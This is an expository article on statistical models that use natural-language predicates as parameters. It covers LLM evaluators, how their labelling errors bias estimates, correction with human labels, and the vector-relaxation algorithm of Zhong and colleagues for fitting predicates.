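# Statistical models with natural-language predicates as parameters

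## What it means for a model's parameter to be a sentence

Statistical models with natural-language predicates as parameters are used for clustering, classification, regression and time series. Some of their parameters are short pieces of text, such as "asks about COVID symptoms", and the rest are ordinary numbers. A language model reads each item in a dataset and judges whether each piece of text is true of it. The answers form columns of ones and zeros, and standard statistical methods fit numerical weights to the columns. Much of the early work came from the University of California, Berkeley, between 2017 and 2024. The models are mainly meant to describe data, so that an analyst with too many documents to read can understand the parameters without having to interpret them separately.

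Older tools need that second round. One common method starts with embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm such as K-means groups nearby vectors and represents each group by the average of its members, which may be a list of several hundred numbers with no evident meaning. To find out what a cluster is about, somebody has to read samples from it. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) point out in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* that this takes time, and takes longer when the cluster has no coherent theme.

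Topic models describe topics with words instead of vectors, but the words can still be hard to interpret. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every text as a mixture of topics and every topic as a distribution over words, so the analyst sees each topic as a list of its most probable words. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted such a model to the opening messages of conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real dialogues with ChatGPT. The list for one topic was "ar prompt description detailed". They had to read the messages behind it to work out that these users wanted prompts for an image-generation program. Their own model described the same use as "requesting graphic design prompts". They compared the two outputs by eye and did not measure whether readers find one more useful, so the example doesn't show how common the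 difficulty is.

The other traditional remedy is to write the features by hand, which is laborious. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes an instructor who drafts a grading rubric from a few essays, realises partway through the pile that grammar matters too, and has to go back to the first essays. The paper also distinguishes scoring items on a supplied list of features, which is what most language-model judges do, from discovering which features belong on the list. A model with predicate parameters has to both discover the features and score items on them.

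### Predicates, denotations and weights

A predicate is a sentence fragment that is true or false of a single item, such as "is sports-related" or "contains code snippets". Its denotation is the function that maps an item to 1 if the predicate is true of it and to 0 if it is false. For example, the denotation of "is sports-related" maps "I love soccer." to 1. The denotation of "discusses the U.S. Election" also maps "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?" to 1, although a keyword search would miss that question because it shares no words with the predicate.

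The phrase "of a single item" means that a predicate must yield a 0 or a 1 for one item taken alone, as "uses polite language" does for a message. This excludes "is more polite than the other messages", which is a comparison, and "the messages are mostly polite", which describes a population.

Strictly, a predicate's denotation depends on how people read its words. In a blog post explaining the method, Ruiqi Zhong defines it as the answer a person would give on seeing the predicate and the item together. Few projects can pay a person to judge every pair, so a language model, called the evaluator, answers instead. Everything below takes the evaluator's answers as given.

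The weight is the ordinary real-valued parameter attached to a predicate. Zhong and colleagues combine predicates and weights in what they call a predicate-conditioned distribution. Take a dataset, K predicates with denotations d₁, d₂ and so on, and one weight for each. The probability of a text x is then

p(x) ∝ exp( w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) + … ), with one term for each of the K predicates.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each text's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all texts in the dataset. The distribution covers only the texts already in the dataset, making some more probable and others less.

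Suppose the dataset has 100 texts, of which 10 are medical, 10 are about athletics and 80 are neither. If all texts are equally likely, each has a probability of 1%. Now suppose "contains a medical concept" has a weight of 2 and "is about athletics" has a weight of −1.

| Kind of text | Number | Weighted sum | Exponential | Number × exponential | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
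| Medical | 10 | 2 | 7.39 | 73.9 | 10% | 46.9% |
| Athletics | 10 | −1 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 10% | 2.3% |
| Neither | 80 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80% | 50.8% |

The medical share rises from 10% to about 47%, and the athletics share falls to about 2%. The remaining 80 texts also become less probable, though neither predicate is true of them, because the probabilities must add up to one.

A weight therefore fixes a ratio of probabilities. With a weight of 2, a medical text is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as a text that differs from it only in not being medical. The share of medical texts also depends on how common they were before weighting. If only one of the 100 texts had been medical and 89 had been neither, the same weight would have raised the medical share from 1% to about 7%. Zhong's post describes the weights in passing as the frequencies of topics, which is fine as a first intuition but is the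 wrong way to read the numbers in a fitted model.

Larger models can use this distribution as a component, roughly as classical statistics uses the normal distribution. Letting the weights drift from one date to the next gives a time-series model, and giving each text one weight much larger than the rest gives a clustering model.

### The simplest full model, and the general problem

Logistic regression is the easiest example to follow. Zhong asks which images posted to Twitter are likely to date from after 2020. An analyst would first think of some features ("depicts a war scene", "contains a medical concept", "features Donald Trump"), mark each one 1 or 0 for every image, and then regress the date label on the marks. In traditional statistics, the features are chosen and marked before the model is fit. Here a language model does the marking, and choosing the features is part of the fit.

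For a yes-or-no label y the model is

P(y = 1 given x) = σ( b + w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) + … ),

where b is an intercept and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each predicate that is true of x adds its weight to the log-odds of a "yes". With more than two classes, every predicate has a separate weight for each class.

This formula is closely related to the predicate-conditioned distribution. If the 100 texts are sampled with equal chance from either the reweighted distribution (y = 1) or the uniform one (y = 0), describing how the two collections differ and guessing which one a text came from are the same calculation. Bayes' rule then gives exactly a logistic regression, with the same weights of 2 and −1 and an intercept of about −0.45. A medical text has a probability of 4.7% under the reweighted distribution and 1% under the uniform one, so the chance that it came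 from the reweighted distribution is about 0.82. For an athletics text, the chance is about 0.19.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, October 2026) describes a simple version of the model, a logistic regression on ten yes-or-no features. One small commercial language model both writes the features and checks them. When the task was to sort news stories into four topics, one of the learned features was "Contains sports-specific terminology (athlete names, team abbreviations, league names)", with an average weight of 0.85 in magnitude. An editor could read a story and say whether the model had marked that feature correctly.

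The general fitting problem has the same shape whatever the model. There is a loss L, a number that grows as the model fits the data worse, and the task is to

minimise L(φ₁, φ₂, …, w) over all lists of K predicates φ and all real-valued weights w.

Once the predicates are fixed, their denotations form a table of zeros and ones, and fitting the weights of a logistic regression to that table is routine. Finding the predicates is harder. They are discrete, so there is no derivative to indicate how to change them, and a small change of wording can flip the answers on a large and unpredictable part of the dataset. There is also no finite list of predicates to choose from. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), who predict hospital readmission from doctors' notes in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, observe that even "smoking status" has endless variants, such as whether the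 patient has quit or, more broadly, substance use.

A learned predicate is one readable summary of a pattern, and others may serve as well. The loss depends on a sentence only through its column of zeros and ones, so two predicates that are true of exactly the same items in the dataset fit equally well, however they are worded. Feng and colleagues met a near-tie of this sort when their method kept returning variants of a smoking question that had nearly the same answers across the clinical notes. Logical dependence between predicates has a similar effect. If every text in a collection is in one of four languages, a text that is in none of the first three must be in the fourth, so a model with an intercept and predicates for the first three gains nothing from a predicate for the fourth.

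### How the idea developed

The proposal to search over language itself goes back to *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018). The paper addresses few-shot learning, in which a system has to learn a concept from a handful of examples. Andreas and his colleagues first trained an interpretation model, a network that takes an image and a description and returns the probability that the two match. To learn a new concept, they held that network fixed and searched for the string that minimised its loss on the examples. A second network, the proposal model, generated candidate strings from the examples, and the system kept the best one. Later methods have mostly kept this separation between generating candidates and evaluating them.

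In a test with images of coloured shapes, the system saw four examples of a concept and judged whether a fifth image matched it. It was right 70% of the time, compared with at most 64% for baselines without a language parameter, and its accuracy rose to 78% when the experimenters gave it the true description. However, the descriptions it inferred rarely matched the true ones, even when its predictions were good, which is a problem for anyone who wants readable parameters. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification*, then questioned the gain in accuracy as well. They found that forcing a prediction through a discrete description can hurt performance, especially when there is little language to train on, and got better results by using language only to shape the image representations during training. Both papers trained their own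 networks to handle the descriptions. The debate changed with general-purpose language models, which can already read and write descriptions without such training.

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used language models to describe data rather than make predictions. Given two collections of text, they searched for a description that is true more often of one than of the other. If one collection contains the sentences that activate a particular neuron in a network, the description might be "is military-related". They noted that searching a space of strings is hard and that verifying a candidate properly requires human judgement. In their system, GPT-3 proposed descriptions after seeing five samples from each collection, and a second model tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts. They evaluated the system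 on 54 classification datasets that already had human-written descriptions, counting a success when one of its top five descriptions was close to the human one. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the datasets without fine-tuning or a verifier. Most of the improvement came from adding these two, which raised the success rate to 61%, and switching to a larger GPT-3 raised it further to 76%.

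Those descriptions were not yet predicates in the sense used here, because the verifier judged which of two texts fitted a description better and did not assign a 0 or 1 to a single text. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) required a description to be true or false of one text. This made it possible to define a description's validity as its average truth value in the first collection minus its average in the second. If 30% of patients on drug A "mention feelings of paranoia" and 10% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.2. The paper also had the user state a goal, because a description can have high validity and still be useless. For example, "achieves higher scores" perfectly separates high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones but doesn't help a user who wants to learn about writing style.

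In the same year, Wang and colleagues applied predicates to clustering, with each cluster consisting of the texts that satisfy its description. The 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues unified clustering, time series and classification by writing all three in terms of the predicate-conditioned distribution. It fits several predicates and their weights together, using a common procedure that represents predicates as vectors and then converts the vectors back into words.

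### Two neighbouring kinds of model

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) uses a single free-form prompt as the model's whole parameter. A language model reads the prompt together with an input and produces the prediction. A second language model looks at a batch of inputs, predictions and correct answers, then rewrites the prompt. In the regression experiments, each batch contains ten of the hundred data points. Users can add prior knowledge in plain English, such as an observation that the outputs rise linearly with the inputs. *Explaining Data Patterns in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that uses a language model to generate strings that might explain a dataset and ranks them by how well each works as a prompt.

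Xiao and colleagues call the result fully interpretable, since every parameter is a sentence. A reader can understand the prompt but cannot see how the language model got from it to a particular prediction, and no separate weights show how much each clause counted. Butler and colleagues make a similar complaint about written-out reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In a logistic regression on predicates, the language model only produces a row of yes-or-no answers. Anyone can redo the remaining arithmetic by hand, or correct one answer and see how the prediction changes. But the regression is less expressive than a single prompt, which can include exceptions and conditional rules that a weighted sum of ten answers cannot represent.

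Concept bottleneck models are much more closely related. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) predict in two stages, f(g(x)). The function g maps an input such as a knee x-ray to a set of named concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and f then predicts from the corrected value. On the x-rays, with ten concepts, the best versions did slightly better than a standard network (a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the best version misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network.

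In those models, people chose the concepts in advance and labelled them in the training data, and g was a network trained to reproduce the labels. Each concept's name merely identified one of the network's outputs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the concepts such networks learned did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. By contrast, an evaluator computes a feature from the wording of the predicate, so changing the words changes the feature, though the evaluator may not understand the words as a person would.

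Feng and colleagues have since combined the two lines of work. They use a language model both to propose the concepts and to extract them, and their formula is the logistic regression given above. They also explain why the answers should stay at 0 or 1. A person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast would answer no. Some bottleneck models instead return a graded value such as 0.2, which carries information about the bird's colouring that the question didn't ask for. This information can improve the classifier's predictions, but the question no longer accurately describes the value.

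Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their image classifier is equivalent to earlier bottleneck models whose concepts are phrases. They say their work differs in also covering clustering and time series, and in how it measures success. Researchers working on concept bottlenecks have mostly reported accuracy on the final task, assuming that the model applies each phrase as a person would. Zhong and colleagues instead plant known predicates in a dataset and measure whether the fitted model recovers them.

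## Having a language model judge whether a predicate is true

Every later step of the fitting procedure uses the evaluator's table of zeros and ones. Butler and colleagues point out that the evaluator's mistakes therefore go directly into the classifier's training data.

### The prompt

Wang and colleagues use a simple prompt. They give the model one predicate and one text, ask whether the predicate is true of the text, and end with "When uncertain, output No." This instruction should make the model miss more of the true cases but wrongly accept fewer of the false ones. That usually helps when a predicate is true of few texts, because many more texts could be wrongly accepted than missed.

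Butler and colleagues put all ten of their features into one prompt with a text, and the evaluator returns a zero or one for each, in order. This takes a tenth as many calls as asking about each one separately. But when the evaluator is asked about one predicate at a time, its answer can depend only on the predicate and the text, as the definition of a denotation requires. In a list, the second predicate may affect the answer to the third, and replacing one predicate during the search could change the columns for the other nine. Language models also favour items in certain positions and lose track of material in the middle, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes, and longer prompts bring out both weaknesses.

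The harm seems to be small for lists of moderate length. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded. Asking up to ten questions about a tweet in one prompt gave results comparable to asking them separately, and the difficulty of the task degraded the answers more than the length of the prompt did. When they put up to 100 tweets into one prompt, six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets.

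Batching can even improve results. *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation* (2026) found that batches of 10 to 20 utterances often worked better than other sizes, possibly because neighbouring lines supplied context. Such context is useful in a dialogue, but with unrelated texts it would make the answer for one text depend on which others shared its prompt. A sensible compromise is to use lists during the search and ask about the final predicates one by one.

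The evaluator can also compare two texts, as the verifier did in the 2022 system for describing differences between collections. Comparison works well for predicates that are a matter of degree. For example, one message may clearly be more polite than another even if it is hard to say whether either is polite. But comparison doesn't give a value for a single text, and the order of the texts can affect the answer, so pairwise methods have to repeat the comparison with the order reversed.

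Some predicates need a stronger evaluator than others. Zhong and colleagues used flan-t5-xl, a small open model, to judge topics such as sports or politics in their tests. For longer predicates describing what ChatGPT users want, they switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest model they trusted for the task. When they studied what makes images memorable, they gave the evaluator captions instead of images, so it could judge only what the captions mentioned.

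Wang and colleagues had trouble clustering texts by writing style. They scored the clusters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With flan-t5-xl as the evaluator, the score was 31, barely above the 27 for random clusters. It rose to 45 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and GPT-4 as the proposer, the model that suggests the predicates. They changed both models at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judging.

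### Which predicates an evaluator can judge

Zhong and colleagues prompt the proposer for predicates that are fairly objective and easy to validate. They rule out "is surprising", because it means different things to different people, and replace the comparison "uses more polite language" with "uses polite language". Butler and colleagues are stricter. Their features must concern the presence of particular words, phrases, named entities or syntactic patterns, and must not require counting, ratios or subjective judgement.

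Neither rule removes the problem. "Uses polite language" is about a single item, but people often disagree about it. Two of the datasets that Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected for *Large Language Model Hacking* contain online requests, each rated for politeness by five people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.26 for one dataset and 0.38 for the other.

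The stricter rule has a different weakness. One feature that Butler and colleagues' system learned for classifying emotions is "Contains negation followed by positive words indicating sarcasm: not great, not nice". An evaluator can easily check for "not great", so it may mark the feature as present in "The weather was not great", even though that sentence is a plain report. A reader of the fitted model will then take the feature's weight as evidence about sarcasm.

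According to Camuffo and colleagues, a language model judging a vague concept falls back on surface features such as fluency or promotional language. Suppose a model predicts which start-ups get funding, using the predicate "describes a strong business idea". If the evaluator in effect marks the well-written pitches, a large positive weight means that investors fund polished writing, but the reader wrongly concludes that they fund strong ideas. The classifier may still predict well, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the error. This threatens the main advantage of these models, because readers are likely to take a clear sentence at face value, while nobody thinks they understand a list of several hundred numbers.

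A fuller definition of the predicate helps, though it makes the parameter longer. Camuffo and colleagues recommend concrete examples of what should count, as in the rating scales used to assess job performance. The proposer prompt in Zhong and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users similarly asks for an explanation and an example after each predicate. The choice of evaluator also matters. In Camuffo and colleagues' demonstrations, changes to the wording, the context or the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The same sentence can therefore have different denotations under different evaluators, so anyone who publishes a fitted model should give the evaluator's name and prompt along with the predicates. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using a language model to annotate concepts that experts themselves dispute.

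### What errors do to an estimate

The evaluator will make mistakes even when the predicate is clear. Suppose a shop wants to know whether customers with late deliveries ask for refunds more often. It has 1,000 customer messages, and "mentions a late delivery" is true of 200 of them. The evaluator catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones, so it marks 240 messages as true, 160 correctly and 80 wrongly. It judges 880 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

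| Evaluator's answer | Correct answer | Messages | Refund requests if the real gap is 10 points and errors are unrelated to refunds | Refund requests if there is no real gap and errors are related to refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 160 | 96 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 720 | 360 | 340 |

In the first scenario, 60% of the customers with late deliveries ask for a refund and 50% of the others do. Among the marked messages, 136 of 240 ask for a refund (56.7%), and among the unmarked ones 384 of 760 do (50.5%). The measured gap is 6.1 points instead of 10, because a third of the marked messages don't mention a late delivery and about 5% of the unmarked ones do. A more cautious evaluator might catch only 60% of the messages that mention a late delivery and accept only 2% of the others. It would miss twice as many late-delivery messages, but the measured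 gap would be closer to the truth, at 7.9 points.

The second scenario is worse because the evaluator's errors create an apparent effect where none exists. Half of all customers ask for a refund, whether or not their delivery was late. But those who want refunds write angrier messages, and the evaluator sometimes mistakes anger for a complaint about lateness. When the delivery was on time, it wrongly marks 15% of messages that request a refund and 5% of those that don't. Its overall accuracy is still 88%, but the refund rate is 58.3% among marked messages and 47.4% among unmarked ones, a gap of 11 points. If the evaluator had made these mistakes mostly on calm messages, the apparent effect would have been negative.

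Fitting predicates probably makes the language model's errors more likely to correlate with the outcome. The search keeps predicates whose judged values predict the outcome, and errors that correlate with the outcome improve that prediction.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general formula. Most regressions solve an equation in which every text contributes a term. Using the evaluator's answers biases that equation by

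the average over texts of (evaluator's answer − correct answer) × (term if the answer is 1 − term if it is 0).

High accuracy makes the first factor zero for most texts, but the remaining errors can still fall where the second factor is large or mostly has one sign. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

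Errors also matter when an analyst compares how often a predicate is true in two groups. In the earlier drug example, the predicate is true of 30% of patients in one group and 10% in the other. The evaluator from the shop example would mark it true of 31% and 17%, which would reduce the measured validity from 0.2 to 0.14.

### How often the conclusion changes

To measure the practical effect, Baumann and colleagues took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in another". For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and others on the models' labels, and checked whether the conclusions about statistical significance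 matched.

With labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, 26% of the differences that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% changed sign. The average error rate across the two groups was 31%. The smallest models reached 50%, close to the 53% that random labels produce. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

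Part of this comes from a strict criterion, under which a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as an error. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold of 0.05 but remained substantial far from it. Current evaluators probably do better, since the models tested are well behind those of late 2026. How much better is hard to infer from their accuracy, because some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the language model's errors did more damage than the same amount of random error would have, as one would expect if the errors are related to the groups being compared. Prompt design explained almost none of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

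The risk also did not depend on how well people agreed with each other. This suggests that making a predicate objective helps readers understand it but doesn't guarantee that errors in judging it will be harmless. The test was weak, though, because Baumann and colleagues had already removed items on which annotators disagreed, and agreement was nearly perfect on most of the remaining tasks.

### Correcting estimates with human labels

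If people label a random sample of the texts, an analyst can estimate the evaluator's bias and subtract it. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. For a simple average, following the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

the evaluator's average on the unlabelled texts + the average of (human label − evaluator's answer) on the labelled texts.

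Suppose the evaluator judges the predicate true for 24% of the items in a large collection. In a random sample, its figure is 25% and people's is 21%. Subtracting this 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 20% for the collection. However inaccurate the evaluator is, its bias cancels because its expected average is the same in the sample as in the rest of the collection. When its answers are poor, the analyst can rely on them less by applying a multiplier to them in both the collection estimate and the correction.

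The amount of human labeling saved depends on how well the model's answers predict the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the predictions explain. The evaluator in the shop example is 88% accurate, but its R² is about 0.43, so a study that needed 200 human labels would still need about 114. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the gains in practice are often small, and poor predictions can make an estimate worse.

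Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, extends the correction to regression. It first trains a model on the labelled texts to predict the human label from the evaluator's answer and other information. Each text then gets the value

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ (probability of having been sampled for labelling),

where the second part applies only to texts that people labelled. If they labelled 100 out of 10,000, each one stands in for 100. A text with a prediction of 0.9 and a human label of 0 gets 0.9 − 90 = −89.1, which is absurd for a single text, but the errors cancel over the whole collection.

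Egami and colleagues tested correcting a language model's labels with 100 human labels per dataset. When a model with 78% accuracy was used to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction, the bias was about zero and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the model and 5.0 without it, so the model added almost nothing.

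Their method was for labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. In a classifier built on predicates, the labels are explanatory variables. Egami and Shin give the formula for this case, which applies the same correction to each text's term in the regression equation.

Baumann and colleagues are less encouraging about such methods. Mixing human and model labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. One correction reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, but the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no language model worked best, with an overall error rate of about 20%. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Egami and colleagues, who check whether an interval contains the true value. A wide interval can contain the true value without establishing that an effect exists.

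Keeping the evaluator's probabilities, instead of only its most likely answer, may narrow the intervals. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this can materially change the efficiency of a human-assisted regression. Feng and colleagues' objection to graded answers doesn't apply here, because the human label is still a 0 or a 1 and the probability only helps to predict it.

Human coders also make mistakes, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) uses an expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automatic ones. In simulations with 50,000 items, two coders labeled about 10% of the items and an expert reviewed some of those. The intervals kept their intended coverage, and when the coders' labels carried useful information, the typical error was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels alone.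 The method defines the correct answer as whatever the expert procedure would decide, so using it for a predicate requires someone to settle whose reading of the words counts.

Egami and Shin also propose a correction that needs no human labels. It uses the pattern of agreement among at least three evaluators to estimate how often each one accepts true cases and how often it accepts false ones. With the rates from the shop example, a 1 becomes (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 and a 0 becomes −0.14, and the average over the 1,000 messages is exactly 20%. The method assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent once the analyst accounts for the correct answer, the other variables in the regression and observed features of the text. Language models with similar training data may well break this assumption. The risk is greater with vague predicates, because three models could all take "strong business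 idea" to mean good prose, and the method would then overestimate their accuracy.

All these corrections apply to predicates the analyst has already chosen. People cannot label a sample for every candidate that a search tries, so the search has to use the evaluator's uncorrected answers. Labelling 200 texts for each of ten final predicates takes 2,000 judgements, which is feasible for many projects. The texts should be a random sample that the search has not used, since it may have selected predicates partly because of the evaluator's errors on the texts it used.

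## Fitting predicates by turning them into vectors and back into words

The simplest way to search for predicates is to ask a language model for a long list of suggestions and ignore the bad ones when fitting the model. Zhong's *Augmenting Statistical Models with Natural Language* describes the process this way for newcomers. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues published in 2024 generates more targeted suggestions. It temporarily replaces a predicate with a vector, improves the vector by gradient descent, and then uses a proposer to put the result into words.

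### The algorithm

One step holds the predicates fixed and fits the weights. The analyst must write this step for each kind of model, but it is usually routine. In classification it is an ordinary logistic regression, and in clustering it assigns each text to the cluster that gives it the highest probability. Zhong and colleagues define the fitness of a list of predicates as the negative of the loss that remains after this step.

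To improve a predicate, the algorithm replaces its denotation d(x) with a score, the dot product

v · e(x),

where e(x) is the embedding of text x, scaled to length one, and v is another vector of length one. The vector v is called the continuous relaxation of the predicate. A score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and it changes smoothly as v moves, so the loss now has a derivative. If the embedding model puts sports articles in roughly one direction, a v that points the same way will give high scores to most of the texts of which "is sports-related" is true.

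For a logistic regression, the derivative is easy to write down. Let p(x) be the model's current probability that the label of x is "yes", and let w be the weight on the score. Gradient descent moves v in the direction

w × [ the sum over all texts of (y − p(x)) e(x) ].

When the weight is positive, v moves towards the embeddings of texts whose probability was too low and away from those whose probability was too high.

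The next step, discretisation, turns v back into words. The algorithm draws texts at random from the dataset, sorts them by score and prompts the proposer to describe the kinds of text that tend to come late in the list. The proposer returns several candidates. The evaluator then checks each candidate against the texts, and the algorithm keeps the five candidates for which the evaluator's answers correlate best with the scores. If the model allows negative weights, the sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because a predicate that is true of low-scoring texts is just as useful with a negative weight.

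On the first pass, the algorithm does this for all the predicates together. Each vector starts at the embedding of a random text. The algorithm alternates ten times between fitting the weights and improving the vectors, and takes the top candidate for each vector. It then refines the predicates one at a time:

1. Set each predicate's column to zero in turn, refit the weights, and pick out the predicate whose removal does the least harm.
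2. Start a new vector at the embedding of a random text, and alternate ten times between fitting the weights and improving this vector. The other predicates stay as words.
3. Turn the vector into five candidates.
4. Refit the model with each candidate in place of the old predicate, and keep whichever of the six fits best.

Refinement cannot make the fit to the data worse, because it replaces a predicate only with a candidate that fits better. But it can stall if no candidate improves the fit, since the same predicate is then still the least useful one in the next round, and the algorithm tries again from another random text. Each round replaces at most one predicate, so with ten rounds and 21 clusters, at least eleven predicates remain unchanged from the first pass.

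The rule in step 1 tends to pick out duplicates, since removing one of two near-identical predicates barely worsens the fit. But some redundancy remains. When Zhong and colleagues clustered messages to ChatGPT, two of the six top-level clusters, one for help with writing and one for feedback, had the same example message.

### One round in a small example

Suppose a shop wants to predict which of its 100 customer messages ask for a refund. Its model has two predicates, "mentions a late delivery" and "contains a greeting". Half the messages of every kind contain a greeting, so greetings don't help predict refunds. Removing the greeting predicate leaves the loss at 61.8, while removing the late-delivery predicate would raise it to 68.6, so the greeting predicate is the one to replace.

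Without it, the model gives every late-delivery message an 80% chance of containing a refund request and every other message a 35% chance. The 35% is too low for messages about damaged items, but the model gives them the same probability as all other messages that aren't about late delivery. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each embedding has only two numbers and that messages of the same kind have identical embeddings.

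| Kind of message | Number | Refund requests | Model's probability | Sum of (y − p) | Embedding | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.14 |
| Damaged item | 20 | 16 | 0.35 | +9 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Other | 60 | 12 | 0.35 | −9 | (0, 1) | −0.71 |

The weighted sum of the embeddings is 9 × (1, 0) − 9 × (0, 1) = (9, −9), or (0.71, −0.71) after scaling to length one. This unit vector's score would reduce the loss faster at first than any other's. The real algorithm finds a good direction by taking many small steps from a random start, but here we can calculate it directly.

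The proposer now receives a list with the "other" messages at the bottom, late deliveries in the middle and damaged items at the top. It might suggest three predicates.

| Predicate | Messages it is true of | Correlation with the score | Loss with this predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions a damaged item" | 20 damaged | 0.92 | 50.0 |
| "complains about an order" | 20 late, 20 damaged, 15 other | 0.65 | 56.7 |
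| "asks about sizes" | 30 other | −0.47 | 59.3 |
| "contains a greeting" (old) | half of each kind | 0 | 61.8 |

The algorithm chooses "mentions a damaged item", and both predicates in the new model get a weight of about 2.8. In this example, the candidates rank in the same order by correlation as by loss, but that won't always happen, because the correlation only measures how well a candidate describes the vector. The algorithm therefore refits the model before it accepts a replacement.

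### The recovery benchmark

To test whether the algorithm recovers the right predicates, Zhong and colleagues ran it on datasets where they already knew the answer. For clustering, they sampled 2,048 texts from each of five collections with topic labels, including news stories, encyclopaedia articles and bills from the US Congress. The collections had 4 to 21 topics each, and each topic had a reference predicate such as "has a topic of sports".

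The classification dataset has 5,000 *New York Times* articles, some of them translated into Spanish, French or German. Each of its 20 classes is defined by a topic, a location and a language, so one class might be articles in English about sports in Japan. The classes combine 12 reference predicates, four for each attribute. The labels give only the class, so the algorithm has to infer that the classes share these attributes.

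The clusters come out in no particular order, so scoring them requires matching each learned predicate to a reference predicate. Zhong and colleagues count the texts on which each pair of predicates is true together, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. Pairing the best match first can produce a smaller total. Suppose learned predicate P shares 60 texts with reference A and 50 with reference B, while Q shares 55 with A and 10 with B. Pairing P with A leaves Q with B, for a total of 70, while pairing P with B and Q with A gives 105.

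Each pair then gets two scores. The first, F1, measures how well the learned predicate picks out the same texts as the reference predicate. For the second, surface similarity, GPT-4 compares the wording of the two predicates and gives 1 if they mean the same, 0.5 if they are related and 0 if they are unrelated.

In classification, the algorithm learns fewer than twelve predicates because one predicate for each attribute is redundant, like the fourth language in the earlier example. Each reference's score is the F1 of the closest learned predicate, so the average is below 1 even when every learned predicate is perfect. If the algorithm learned nine predicates perfectly and the attributes were evenly mixed, the three unmatched references would score about 0.25 each and the average would be about 0.81.

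### How well it did

Zhong and colleagues used ten refinement steps with five candidates per step, and averaged every result over five random seeds. They also tested a version of the algorithm without relaxation, which picks five of the proposer's suggestions at random instead of using a vector to choose them, and a version without refinement, which stops after the first pass. In plain prompting, the proposer receives sample texts and keeps suggesting predicates until there are enough.

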